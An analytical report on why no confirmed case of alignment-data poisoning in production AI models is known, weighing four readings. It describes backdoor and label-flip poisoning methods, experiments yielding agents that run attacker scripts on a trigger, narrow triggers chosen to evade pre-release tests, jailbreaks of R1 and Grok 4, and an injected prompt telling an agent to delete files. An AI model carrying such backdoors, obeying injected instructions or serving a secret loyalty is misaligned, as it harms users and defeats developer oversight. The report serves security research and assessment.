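# The absence of confirmed alignment-data poisoning in production AI models

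## What alignment data is, how it can be poisoned, and what would confirm a case

Developers use alignment data to shape how a language model behaves once it has learned to write. The data consists of example requests paired with good answers, records of which answers people preferred, and scores that reward some answers over others. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to make the trained model behave as an attacker wants. Researchers have poisoned alignment data in experiments since at least 2023, and several of the resulting models misbehaved when triggered but passed ordinary tests. As of late 2026, there is no known public confirmation of alignment-data poisoning in a production model, meaning one that its developer offers to users.

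Confirmed cases may be absent because the risk is low, because attacks go unnoticed, or for other reasons. To weigh these explanations, a reader needs to know how developers make a chat model, who can access the data at each step, and what would count as a confirmed case.

### From raw text to a chat model

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. Developers train the model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, most of it from the public web, adjusting its numerical parameters (its weights) until it predicts well. A token is a word or a piece of one. Anyone who publishes a web page may contribute to this text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists personal websites and blog posts among its sources. Pretraining text is not alignment data, but the effects of poison planted in it can persist in the finished model.

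A pretrained model continues text fluently but converses poorly, so developers train it further on example requests paired with good answers, a stage called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning. According to Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, these pairs come from human annotators or from pipelines in which other AI models help write them, and developers cannot always verify what third parties send. Contractors, the firms that employ them, and whoever controls a model that drafts the answers therefore have access to the training data. Researchers have studied how easily an attacker could get a job with such a contractor much less than they have studied the open web.

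Preference training follows. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chat model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person marks the better one. The developer uses many such records to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of answer people chose. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model to earn high scores. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the preference records.

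A dishonest annotator can have a lot of influence over alignment data. In a public Anthropic dataset that many poisoning experiments use, the same person wrote the prompt and ranked the two answers. Ordinary users can influence alignment data too, because many providers periodically train on their upvotes and downvotes.

In some reinforcement learning, the reward comes from a program that checks whether code runs or a sum is correct, so no human ratings are needed. Sanderson and colleagues argue that an attacker who works through preference labels then has nothing to corrupt, at least when one trusted party runs the training. An employee who could edit the checking program could still corrupt the reward, and employees who maintain the data pipeline can usually access every other stage as well.

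### A poisoned pair and a flipped label

Suppose a company is building a cooking assistant. One of its instruction examples asks how long to boil an egg and gives the answer "About nine minutes for a firm yolk." An attacker adds a near copy in which the request mentions that the egg will go on a blue plate and the answer ends with the extra word "Quack." The attacker then writes similar records about rice, soup and toast, each pairing a blue plate with "Quack." A model that learns this pattern will answer other cooking questions normally but add "Quack" whenever a user mentions a blue plate. The blue plate is the trigger, and the hidden behaviour it sets off is a backdoor.

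An attacker can poison preference data with a smaller change. Suppose a record contains the same blue-plate request and two candidate answers, one plain and one with the quack, and an honest annotator has marked the plain answer as better. The attacker swaps the labels without changing the text.

The arithmetic of training then works for the attacker. For each record, a reward model typically minimises the quantity

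−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where r is the score that the reward model gives an answer and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. After the swap, the same procedure pushes up the score of the quacking answer.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, distinguish such label flips from injection, in which the attacker adds new preference records. They also prove that in a simplified, log-linear form of DPO, each flip shifts the gradient (the direction in which training moves the model) by a fixed amount, regardless of the model's current state. An attacker could therefore work out beforehand which flips add up to the desired result. The number needed is at least ‖g‖/2β, where ‖g‖ measures how strongly the honest data push training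 away from the attacker's target and β is a setting of the training method. This result helps explain how the attack works more than it helps someone carry it out, because real language models are not log-linear and, even in the simplified case, finding the best set of flips is computationally hard in general.

A user who can only vote on a model's responses has to poison the data less directly. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) invented an animal called a "wag" and asked a model to pick at random between a sentence saying that wags exist and one saying they do not. The attacker upvoted the false sentence whenever it appeared. After training on these votes, models of about 7 billion parameters made false statements about wags in quite different contexts. However, the poisoned records made up a tenth of the 2,000 in the training set, a far larger share than a single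 user of a popular chatbot would supply.

### Evidence from experiments

The best-known result, from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), concerns pretraining. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems) and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with innocent text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

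They measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. At a rise of 50, the writing was already visibly degraded. The effect depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. One hundred poisoned documents were too few at any model size. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training in models of all four sizes, even though those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

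Souly and colleagues then tested the poisoning of alignment data by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on a mixture that included harmful requests followed by a trigger and a compliant answer. Again, the backdoor's success depended largely on the absolute number of poisoned examples.

ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, a trade-press article, applies the figure of 250 documents to a model "of any size", but the largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters. Anthropic itself says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviour more harmful than gibberish. It adds that attackers struggle mainly with getting their documents into a training set, and that needing fewer documents does not help them much with that.

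Some of the clearest measurements of preference-data poisoning come from Sanderson and colleagues, who used DPO to train Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on preference records about harmful requests. In a fraction of the records, they added a trigger phrase to the prompt and flipped the label. Poisoning 1.5% of the records made the trained model comply with 92.8% of harmful requests containing the phrase, and poisoning 2% made it comply with all of them. Poisoning only the data for a reward model left the compliance rate near zero, even at 5%.

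Older work had already found that reward models were easy to corrupt and that the chat models trained on them were much harder to corrupt. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an attack by a malicious annotator. Poisoning 0.5% of the preference data cut the reward model's accuracy at spotting harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. The attacker had to mislabel around 5% of the data for the backdoor to survive the whole RLHF process in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The main set-up also included the poisoned conversations in the supervised stage, which may help explain why the attack succeeded at a poisoning rate where Sanderson and colleagues' reward-model attack failed. However, Rando and Tramèr report that their attack also works when the supervised stage is not poisoned.

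DPO poisoning does not always succeed so easily either. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the preference pairs to make models take a negative stance towards AI when the subject came up. The attack worked on 30% of held-out prompts for a model from the Pythia family and on 7% for a Qwen model, even though both models had come to favour the poisoned answer on more than 98% of the poisoned training pairs. A model can evidently learn to prefer the bad answer when given two to compare and still seldom write such an answer itself. Success rates from a single experiment are therefore a poor guide to how well an attack would work on a different model or with a different goal.

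The most worrying demonstration so far again used poisoned pretraining data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent, which carries out tasks by issuing commands on a computer, and used only clean data for instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it.

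The researchers compared two kinds of poison. One imitated conversations in which an assistant issued the malicious command. The other consisted of ordinary-looking technical documents stating as fact that certain file paths call for that command. The documents worked far better. When a user's request included a file path containing the word "anthropic", the 4-billion-parameter agent poisoned with the documents issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 3.2% for the imitation conversations. The rate for the 0.6-billion-parameter agent was 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the rate for the largest agent was only 10.5%.

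Counting the attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works makes it look more effective, though a deployed agent does handle a great many prompts. The success rate also depends on the number of poisoned documents. The 0.1% share was about half a million documents here. With only 2,500, still using the rare string, the success rate fell to 1.4% in a single training run. The 250 documents that were enough to make a model produce gibberish may therefore not be enough to make an agent run malicious code.

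### Attacks that go by the same name

Journalists and vendors often use "data poisoning" for attacks that don't involve training data, and researchers also use the term inconsistently. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that some papers use "poisoning" only for altered training data, while others also apply it to attacks in which the attacker trains the model and hands it over compromised.

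In weight tampering, the attacker skips training and edits the model's parameters directly. PoisonGPT, an altered model that researchers uploaded to a public site in 2023, is the usual example. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* describes a similar attack on a running model, in which the security firm Eclypsium changed the weights in a server's memory without touching the training data. A model on the tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attack took less than a minute, but it required network access to particular components and certain security settings to be switched off.

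Malicious code packed with a model file is a more conventional kind of malware. Some file formats can hold instructions that run when someone loads the model, and the model itself may still answer every question correctly. But the damage alone does not identify the method. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can also let an attacker run code on the victim's machine, and Hu and colleagues' agent did so with nothing hidden in its files.

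In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in a document or web page that the model reads while it is working. ExecutiveGov's article on data poisoning includes a case where such instructions got ChatGPT to leak personal data from a Google Drive account. It also includes the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites whose pages chatbots have cited. A chatbot that searches the web can find a false article and repeat it without any change to its weights. If a developer later collects that article for pretraining, it would become training data, but a chatbot's citation of it does not show that this has happened.

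A rough way to separate some of these causes is to ask the same question in a fresh conversation, with web search and outside documents switched off. If the odd answer disappears, an injected instruction or a bad search result probably caused it. If it persists, the cause is probably in the weights, and only the training records can show whether someone poisoned the data or edited the weights afterwards.

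### Five conditions for a confirmed incident

For a case to count as a confirmed incident of alignment-data poisoning, all of the following must hold.

1. Someone acted deliberately. Careless data collection can produce the same harm with no attacker involved. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, simulated a company that meant to collect balanced news and ended up with articles hostile to Joe Biden. They fine-tuned OpenAI's models on sets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 were slanted. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score for bias. From the outside, such an accident could look just like sabotage.

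2. The act altered alignment data: instruction examples, preference records or reward signals. A pretraining attack of the kind Hu and colleagues carried out would fail this condition even if it struck a commercial product. That may seem pedantic, since users would suffer either way. But an attacker on pretraining needs only a website, while an attacker on alignment data needs a contractor's job, a feedback button or a way into a company's files. A case of one kind says rather little about how often the other occurs.

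3. The poisoned data went into a production model. A corrupted dataset on a model hub (a public site such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload models and datasets) harms no users until a developer trains on it and releases the result. Developers also discard a great deal of data before training. This condition rules out every experiment described so far, and it rules out a break-in at a data supplier when nobody can show that altered records reached a model.

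4. The poison changed how the released model behaves. Poison often fails. Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor through instruction tuning, and clean preference training then brought its success rate to near zero. It had not quite gone: further poison at the preference stage brought it back. Hu and colleagues' backdoor, on the other hand, came through clean preference training almost untouched. A plausible reason is that the preference data in both studies taught models to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes a backdoor for answering them and has little bearing on one that runs a shell command. An investigator therefore has to examine the model that users actually received, because finding poison at an earlier stage does not settle what came out at the end.

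5. Evidence beyond the model's outputs establishes what happened. Strange answers have too many possible causes. Hu and colleagues could attribute the malicious command to their poison because they had also trained models on clean data, and those models never issued it, with or without the trigger. Nobody outside a company has a clean twin of its commercial model to compare. Even if the methods that researchers have tried for detecting backdoors worked perfectly, they would reveal a hidden behaviour and leave open who put it there and by what route. What would settle the matter is the poisoned records themselves, logs that show who added or changed them, or an admission by the attacker or the developer. Outsiders can sometimes find the records when the dataset is public. For a commercial model, most of this evidence sits with the developer, its suppliers and the attacker.

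## Four readings of the missing incidents

As of early October 2026, no publicly known case meets all five conditions. Perhaps few people can reach alignment data and fewer would bother to poison it. Perhaps someone has poisoned it, but nobody noticed or nobody disclosed it. Perhaps it has already happened publicly and the five conditions are too strict. Or perhaps attackers have only recently had much to gain. More than one of these can be true, and *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives some support to all four.

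### The risk is low

The main argument for low risk is that attackers lack access to the training data. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts published attacks on language models by what each assumes the attacker can do. Most assume that the attacker can insert or alter part of the training data, and some assume control of all of it. The paper calls this assumption "often unjustified". Large developers seldom disclose their training data, even when they let anyone download the finished model, as Meta does with Llama. They also supervise the writing and annotation of instruction and preference data, then clean the results. An outsider therefore has no easy way to insert a poisoned preference record unless the developer trains on a public dataset or on user feedback.

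He and colleagues add that attackers lose control of their poison once it enters the pipeline. Someone who corrupts instruction examples usually doesn't know what preference data will follow or which training method the developer will use, and either could remove the poison's effect. The experiments only partly support this. Clean preference training nearly erased the backdoor in Sanderson and colleagues' experiment, but not the one in Hu and colleagues'.

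Even so, He and colleagues do not rule out alignment-data poisoning. They want researchers to show how an attacker would gain access, and they suggest some ways to try. An attacker could take annotation work through a crowd-work platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and deliberately mislabel texts, or give annotators ambiguous material that they will tend to judge with a bias.

Banerjee and Aarne also think that poisoning this data mostly takes an insider. Their main exception is user feedback, the route that Hillel and colleagues tested. But they think keeping the data private also has a drawback, because an insider can read the developer's data filters and write records that pass them. They add that companies expect attacks from the public web, so they probably vet their private data less strictly. They offer no evidence for that last point, though it is plausible. If they are right,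 privacy reduces the number of possible attackers but makes the remaining ones more likely to succeed.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found similar reasons for not worrying. Among those who considered poisoning irrelevant to their work, the most common reason, with 14 mentions, was that outsiders could not reach the training data. Eight doubted that there was an attacker. One wrote, "we do not think any actor would be sufficiently motivated to attempt it".

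A respondent to the same survey said that employees of a partner company who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work, harming the models. This remark is anonymous and uncorroborated, predates ChatGPT, and falls far short of the five conditions, but it illustrates how an insider could act from a motive as ordinary as fear of losing a job.

Attackers may also have easier ways to get what they want. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that real attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tricks and leave the sophisticated algorithms to researchers. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, for attacks that used such algorithms and found none. They also looked at phishing pages that had left a security company's detector unsure, about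 9,000 in July 2022 alone, and in the small subset they examined most closely they found evasion techniques that had been around for decades. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites them for the lack of evidence that any real intruder has used gradients to evade detection. All of this concerns fooling a finished model, so it applies to poisoning only by analogy, and Apruzzese and colleagues admitted at the end of their conference slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Banerjee and Aarne make the economic argument about tampering with AI models specifically. They expect criminals to earn more from ransomware or data theft. They consider a scheme in which someone poisons a model that hedge funds consult, so that it favours certain shares, and buys those shares first, but they judge it too laborious and unpredictable to compete with simpler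 crimes. The argument does little to rule out governments, which they consider the most likely attackers and which don't need the money.

The absence of a confirmed case also carries some weight because people have been looking for one. Finding the first would make a researcher's name and help a security firm sell its products, yet nobody has produced poisoned records from a production model's alignment data. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One of the paper's categories covers attacks that academics carried out without malice, sometimes on production systems, where it is unclear who would want to do the same maliciously. But researchers can search only public datasets and query only the models they have access to. Keeping alignment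 data private protects it from attackers but also prevents outside researchers from checking it for poisoning.

### Attacks go unseen or unreported

Dave Banerjee makes the general argument for hidden attacks in an essay for The Substrate, an IAPS newsletter. He knows of only two successful operations in which states sabotaged each other's technology, both of them well known. In Operation Merlin, the CIA passed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran. The Stuxnet malware, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. He suspects survivorship bias, or generalising from only the cases that remain visible, because "the most successful sabotage operations are precisely the ones we never hear about". A company or government would rather not admit that someone had tampered with its systems, and the attacker gains nothing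 by boasting.

This would plausibly apply to alignment data too. A developer that found poisoned preference records would have to tell customers that it had sold them a compromised product, and an attacker who boasted about a working backdoor would soon lose it.

Some evidence suggests that a victim might not know its model had been poisoned. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report an estimate that poison takes around six months to show up in a newly trained model, and warn that the model's owner may be unaware of it even then. *Secret loyalties in government AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes an experiment in which auditors who could only query the model failed to find a planted goal. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), based on interviews with 28 organisations, found that practitioners lacked the tools to detect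 and respond to attacks on their machine-learning systems, though the study is old enough that this may be true of few large AI developers today.

Grosse and colleagues' survey shows that some incidents stay private even when the victim knows about them. Of the 139 respondents, 24 said they had seen someone get around an AI system at their organisation. The survey was anonymous and was meant to count incidents that the media had not covered. Even so, nine replies had too little detail to establish what had happened, and one person refused to take part, citing confidentiality. But only two respondents described poisoning, so the survey gives little reason to suspect a large number of hidden cases.

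Banerjee acknowledges a limit to his argument. His essay opens with an imagined attack in which Chinese intelligence poisons a coding assistant so that it writes exploitable bugs whenever it recognises American software, but he doubts this would work. He calls a backdoor that fires across all American code "trigger-happy" and thinks it quite plausible that someone would catch it in testing before release. An attacker could instead choose an obscure trigger, such as the text "var_47", but the backdoor would then affect only code containing that text.

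An attacker who makes this concession can still choose targets. As Banerjee points out, spies could plant the obscure phrase in systems they had already broken into. Banerjee and Aarne describe a variant that activates only when the input contains both signs of American code and a second string, such as a company's name, that the developer's tests are unlikely to include. The absence of confirmed incidents is therefore better evidence against crude, widespread backdoors than against narrow ones. However, a narrow backdoor requires a second operation to deliver the trigger, and an attacker who can already write to the target's files may not need a poisoned model.

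A more basic weakness is that the argument is equally consistent with fifty hidden poisonings and with none. It is a reason not to treat an empty record as proof of safety, but it is no reason to believe that anyone has attacked. To infer attacks from the silence, we would need some idea of how often victims notice a poisoning and how often it becomes public. Banerjee's two examples did become public, despite the resources and secrecy of the states behind them.

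### The record is not empty

Some people in AI security say that a first case has already been found. In February 2025, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator wrote for 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty programme for generative AI, that well-documented cases had been "few and far between until now". They presented R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a real-world example. Pliny is a pseudonymous researcher who publishes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get models to ignore their safety rules. A prompt that mentioned his work got R1 to drop its safeguards while the model was offline. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that it must have learned this from his public collection of jailbreaks.

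Lakera, a company that sells protection against such attacks, says that poisoning has "moved from theory to practice". Its list of incidents includes R1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and xAI's Grok 4. In the Qwen case, a search tool fetched malicious text from the web. The list also includes a demonstration in which researchers hid instructions in the description of a joke-telling tool, and academic papers on image generators and on poison that spreads through AI-written training data. If poisoning covers anything that corrupts what a model reads, at any time and for any purpose, then there are recorded cases, but we can learn very little from them about how often anyone corrupts preference labels.

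Banerjee and Aarne are more careful with their categories, and they too write that attacks are "already occurring in the wild". They mean attacks on AI integrity, which include any secret or unauthorised modification of an AI system. They again cite R1 as an example, and class that case as poisoning of pretraining data. So even if the claim about R1 is correct, by their classification it would not be alignment-data poisoning.

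The most persuasive version of this reading doesn't require an attacker. Banerjee says that Pliny "inadvertently backdoored" Grok 4, because xAI had trained it on X posts full of Pliny's jailbreaks. He thinks this shows that public text pairing a trigger with a behaviour can produce a working backdoor in a production model. If that can happen by accident, someone could presumably make it happen on purpose. Such an accident would show that production models can absorb backdoors from their training data, but not whether anyone has tried to poison alignment data or could get access to it.

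### It is still early

A backdoor in a chatbot produces text, which usually does harm only if a person acts on it, whereas a backdoor in an agent can run a command on the user's machine, as Hu and colleagues' did. On this reading, attackers had little reason to plant backdoors until companies began to give agents access to their systems, so the lack of confirmed incidents before then is weak evidence about the years ahead.

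ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* reports that Microsoft researchers edited ten neurons to make an agent that passed its evaluations and then ran an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. The trigger could be as simple as the date changing to 2027. The researchers consider this a security concern because agents "now frequently run unattended with privileged system access". They tampered with the weights directly, but an attacker who inserted the backdoor through training data would gain the same access. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in the wild, and Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, complained that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence".

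Banerjee and Aarne apply similar reasoning to governments, and think it unlikely that a state would currently spend heavily on degrading a rival's AI models. States have previously sabotaged nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. Banerjee and Aarne don't think the United States and China are urgently racing to build human-level AI, or that AI is central to weapons development. They expect this to change as AI spreads. They argue that if North Korea learned the US government was using AI agents to speed up its paperwork, it would have a strong incentive to backdoor those agents. They cite a survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI daily or several times a week.

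The longer-term worry is secret loyalty, in which an AI covertly serves someone other than its legitimate users and developer. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that the incentive to control AI systems grows as they become more capable and autonomous. According to Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, a secret loyalty would be catastrophic only if the AI is loyal, hides its loyalty, and is capable enough to act on it. He expects all three to be possible within the next few years.

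He thinks a secretly loyal AI is easier to defend against than one that develops harmful goals of its own. There are relatively few people or governments it could plausibly be serving, so investigators can check for them one at a time. Different companies' models are also unlikely to share the same hidden loyalty, so they could be used to check each other. Successful attacks therefore won't necessarily increase as much as the motives for them.

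Some newer attackers want to make AI models less useful rather than control them. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who hope to do this by filling the internet with misleading material. Artists have also taken up Nightshade, which subtly alters images so that models learn badly from them. These people can reach public data much more easily than alignment data, and TechRadar notes that companies filter what they collect. Unlike spies, protesters often want publicity, so Banerjee's point about attackers keeping quiet applies less well to them.

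The early reading better explains why nobody has reported a command-running backdoor than why nobody has confirmed any alignment-data poisoning. Chatbots had millions of users before agents became common, and a government could already have wanted to slant their political answers. Banerjee and Aarne take that possibility seriously but expect evaluators to notice, because a general slant shows up in ordinary questioning. If attackers became interested only when agents spread, some of their first attempts could still be going through training, given the six-month delay that Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator describe.

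### What would separate the readings

Much of the disagreement comes down to facts that someone could, at least in principle, establish:

- Do the reported poisonings of R1, Grok 4 and other production models hold up? This depends on what their developers trained on, at which stage, and whether anyone planted the material deliberately.
- How much do demonstrations on model hubs show about the risk to products?
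- If someone poisoned a production model's alignment data, would the developer or anyone else detect it, and would they recognise it as deliberate?
- Would a developer that found such an attack disclose it, and does anything oblige it to?
- How often do people attack comparable systems, such as spam filters and recommendation engines that learn from their users' behaviour? Frequent attacks there would make it harder to argue that nobody has the motive, and rare ones would make it easier.

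## Reported poisonings of production models

### What the registries contain

Two public registries, the AI Incident Database and MITRE ATLAS, are the obvious places to look for a confirmed case. The AI Incident Database includes press reports on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse in 2016, and on PoisonGPT, the subject of Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). PoisonGPT was a demonstration, so a report in the database does not always mean that an attacker harmed anyone.

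The case studies in ATLAS are easier to count, because MITRE, an American non-profit, publishes the catalogue as a single file and labels each one as an incident or an exercise. As of 5 August 2026, the latest release of MITRE ATLAS (2026) contained 68 case studies: 18 incidents and 50 exercises. Exercises are mostly tests and demonstrations by security researchers, and incidents are mostly the work of real attackers. In one incident, however, researchers got into the files of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, through a misconfigured server. An attacker with the same access could have altered the training data, but ATLAS does not report that anyone did.

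Judging by the descriptions, two of the 18 incidents involve poisoned training data. One is Tay. In the other, someone uploaded altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a malware-sharing service, and corrupted data that antivirus models learn from. No incident or exercise involves poisoned alignment data (instruction examples or preference records). The closest incident involves alleged copying rather than poisoning. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax sent Claude about 16 million queries and trained their own models on the answers.

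The exercise most directly about poisoned training data concerns the public web. Many large datasets are lists of web addresses whose contents each developer downloads separately, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can change what later developers receive. Researchers from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere found enough of these domains for sale to poison ten popular datasets.

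The ATLAS definition of training-data poisoning would cover a swapped preference label, so a narrow definition does not explain the absence of cases in ATLAS. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data*, an entry in a sister catalogue, gives the definition as modifying "the underlying data or its labels". MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) gave a total of 33 case studies in September 2025. MITRE has since added 35 more, none of which involves poisoned training data of any kind. More than half of the 35 involve prompt injection.

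However, the catalogue depends on what people submit. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes contributions from companies such as Microsoft and CrowdStrike and a process for the wider community to propose case studies. A security firm can test a finished chatbot for prompt injection without the developer's help, but it cannot check whether an annotator has poisoned the developer's private data. The new entries therefore probably reflect what outsiders can study as well as what attackers do. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so the count could soon change.

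The incidents give some support to the idea that attackers have easier options than poisoning. In July 2025, someone used an access token with overly broad permissions to add malicious code to an extension for Amazon Q, a coding assistant. The code contained a prompt instructing an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon included it in a release four days later, though a syntax error stopped it from running. The attacker tried to do damage with a written instruction and didn't touch any training data.

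Companies sometimes describe their own entries more dramatically than MITRE does. Trend Micro, a security company, says a case study it submitted is based on a "real-world data poisoning attack". MITRE classifies the same case in ATLAS as an exercise and titles it "AI Model Tampering via Supply Chain Attack". Trend Micro's researchers had found more than 8,000 exposed container registries, which are online stores of packaged software. About 70% of them let outsiders overwrite their contents, which included some AI models. The ATLAS entry describes what an attacker could have done with that access and mentions no poisoned training records.

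### Four cases against the five conditions

The best-known claims about poisoned production models come from blogs and news reports. None of the four cases below is among the 68 in ATLAS.

| Case | Deliberate act? | Alignment data? | Reached a production model? | Changed its behaviour? | Evidence beyond the model's outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Unclear | Not shown | Inferred from its answers | Claimed, on the basis of one prompt | None offered |
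| Grok 4 | Apparently not | Not shown | Inferred from its answers | Claimed, but live search could explain it | None offered |
| Pravda network | Yes | Not shown | Through web search; not shown in training | Affected some answers, probably through search | Of the websites, but not of training on them |
| Poison Fountain | Yes, openly declared | No, it targets web crawlers | Not shown | Not shown | Of the attempt only |

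No case comes close to meeting all five conditions. R1 and Grok 4 behaved oddly, but there is little evidence that anyone planned to poison their training data. The people behind Pravda and Poison Fountain clearly acted on purpose, but nobody has shown that their material changed a model through training.

### Jailbreak prompts in DeepSeek R1 and Grok 4

The claim about DeepSeek R1 rests on the model's response to a single prompt to research what Pliny the Liberator had said about freeing AI models from their restrictions, free itself, and give an answer that made it obvious that it had done so. Figueroa and Pliny say the prompt worked offline, and they attribute this to Pliny's GitHub repository, which held jailbreaks for more than 25 models.

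The result has other possible explanations. Pliny has a large following, so R1's training data could have included social media posts or news articles about him but not the repository. The prompt could also have worked as an ordinary jailbreak, since it contains an explicit instruction to drop restrictions. Figueroa and Pliny could have replaced Pliny's name with an invented one to see whether R1 still complied, or looked for long passages in R1's answer that matched the repository word for word, but they report neither test. They offer as confirmation the prompt's success and an earlier post on X in which Figueroa called it data poisoning. They cite no statement from DeepSeek and no record of R1's training data.

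Figueroa and Pliny also argue from timing. Dominick Romano, who hosts online discussions about AI, predicted the six-month delay they describe in July 2024, and R1's behaviour came to light in late January 2025. But they do not establish when Pliny published the relevant jailbreaks or when DeepSeek collected its data, and without those dates the prediction would fit almost any model released that month.

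Even if the repository was in R1's training data, this would not be a confirmed case of alignment-data poisoning. Figueroa and Pliny refer to "training or fine-tuning" without saying which. If DeepSeek collected the repository with the rest of the public web, it was pretraining data, which is how Banerjee and Aarne classify it. The case would be much more relevant if DeepSeek had used the jailbreaks as instruction examples, but there is no evidence that it did.

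Both authors also have a stake in the claim. Pliny wrote the repository whose influence they describe, and 0DIN advertises its vulnerability scanner and detection platform on the same page as the article. These interests are a good reason to want an independent test, though they don't make the claim false.

A similar jailbreak that Pliny pulled off on Qwen 2.5-Max at about the same time is better explained by web search. The technology news site The Stack reported that he used an 11-word prompt to get obscene song lyrics out of the model. Pliny said he had used the model's search tool to feed it text he had put online, though some observers called this poisoning of training data. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, classified the attack as a form of prompt injection, but added that it could easily become data poisoning if a model learned from Pliny's repositories.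 The same text can therefore produce a jailbreak through either search or training, so the claim about R1 depends heavily on search having been off.

Pliny also said that he had "seeded" the text online months earlier. He evidently wanted models to come across his jailbreaks, but it is less clear whether he wanted developers to train on them. Banerjee writes that there is no evidence that Pliny has been secretly poisoning public repositories.

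Banerjee says that the prompt "!Pliny" alone was enough to strip away Grok 4's safeguards. An ordinary jailbreak is a less convincing explanation for this than it is for R1, because the prompt doesn't tell the model to do anything. Grok must have learned to connect the word with unrestricted behaviour from somewhere other than the prompt. Banerjee's explanation, that it came from training on X posts, is plausible, because people may have repeatedly posted the tag next to jailbreak text.

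But Grok can also search X while it answers. If it looked up "!Pliny", it could have found the same posts and followed the instructions in them, as Qwen did with the text its search tool fetched. Banerjee reports no test with search switched off and quotes no training records or statement from xAI. Given what happened with Qwen, live search seems at least as likely an explanation as training.

Even if the trigger worked without search, the case would not meet the first condition, because Banerjee considers the backdoor accidental. It would probably not meet the second either, because he treats the X posts as pretraining data.

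### The Pravda network

Pravda is a network of roughly 150 pro-Russian websites that has published millions of articles. Banerjee says its operators optimise them for AI web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI companies. In 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that chatbots were repeating the network's false claims.

A later study, which Banerjee calls preliminary, found a much smaller problem. Banerjee reports that only 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation. The chatbots rarely referred to Pravda sites, and when they did, it was almost always in response to narrow questions on topics with little reliable coverage. The researchers attributed this to "data voids", subjects that trustworthy outlets have not written about, so a chatbot that searches for them finds whatever low-quality pages exist.

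These two findings may not contradict each other. If NewsGuard asked mostly about stories that only Pravda sites had covered, it would have got more false answers than researchers who asked broader questions. NewsGuard did not release its prompts, so nobody outside the company can check this or repeat its test exactly.

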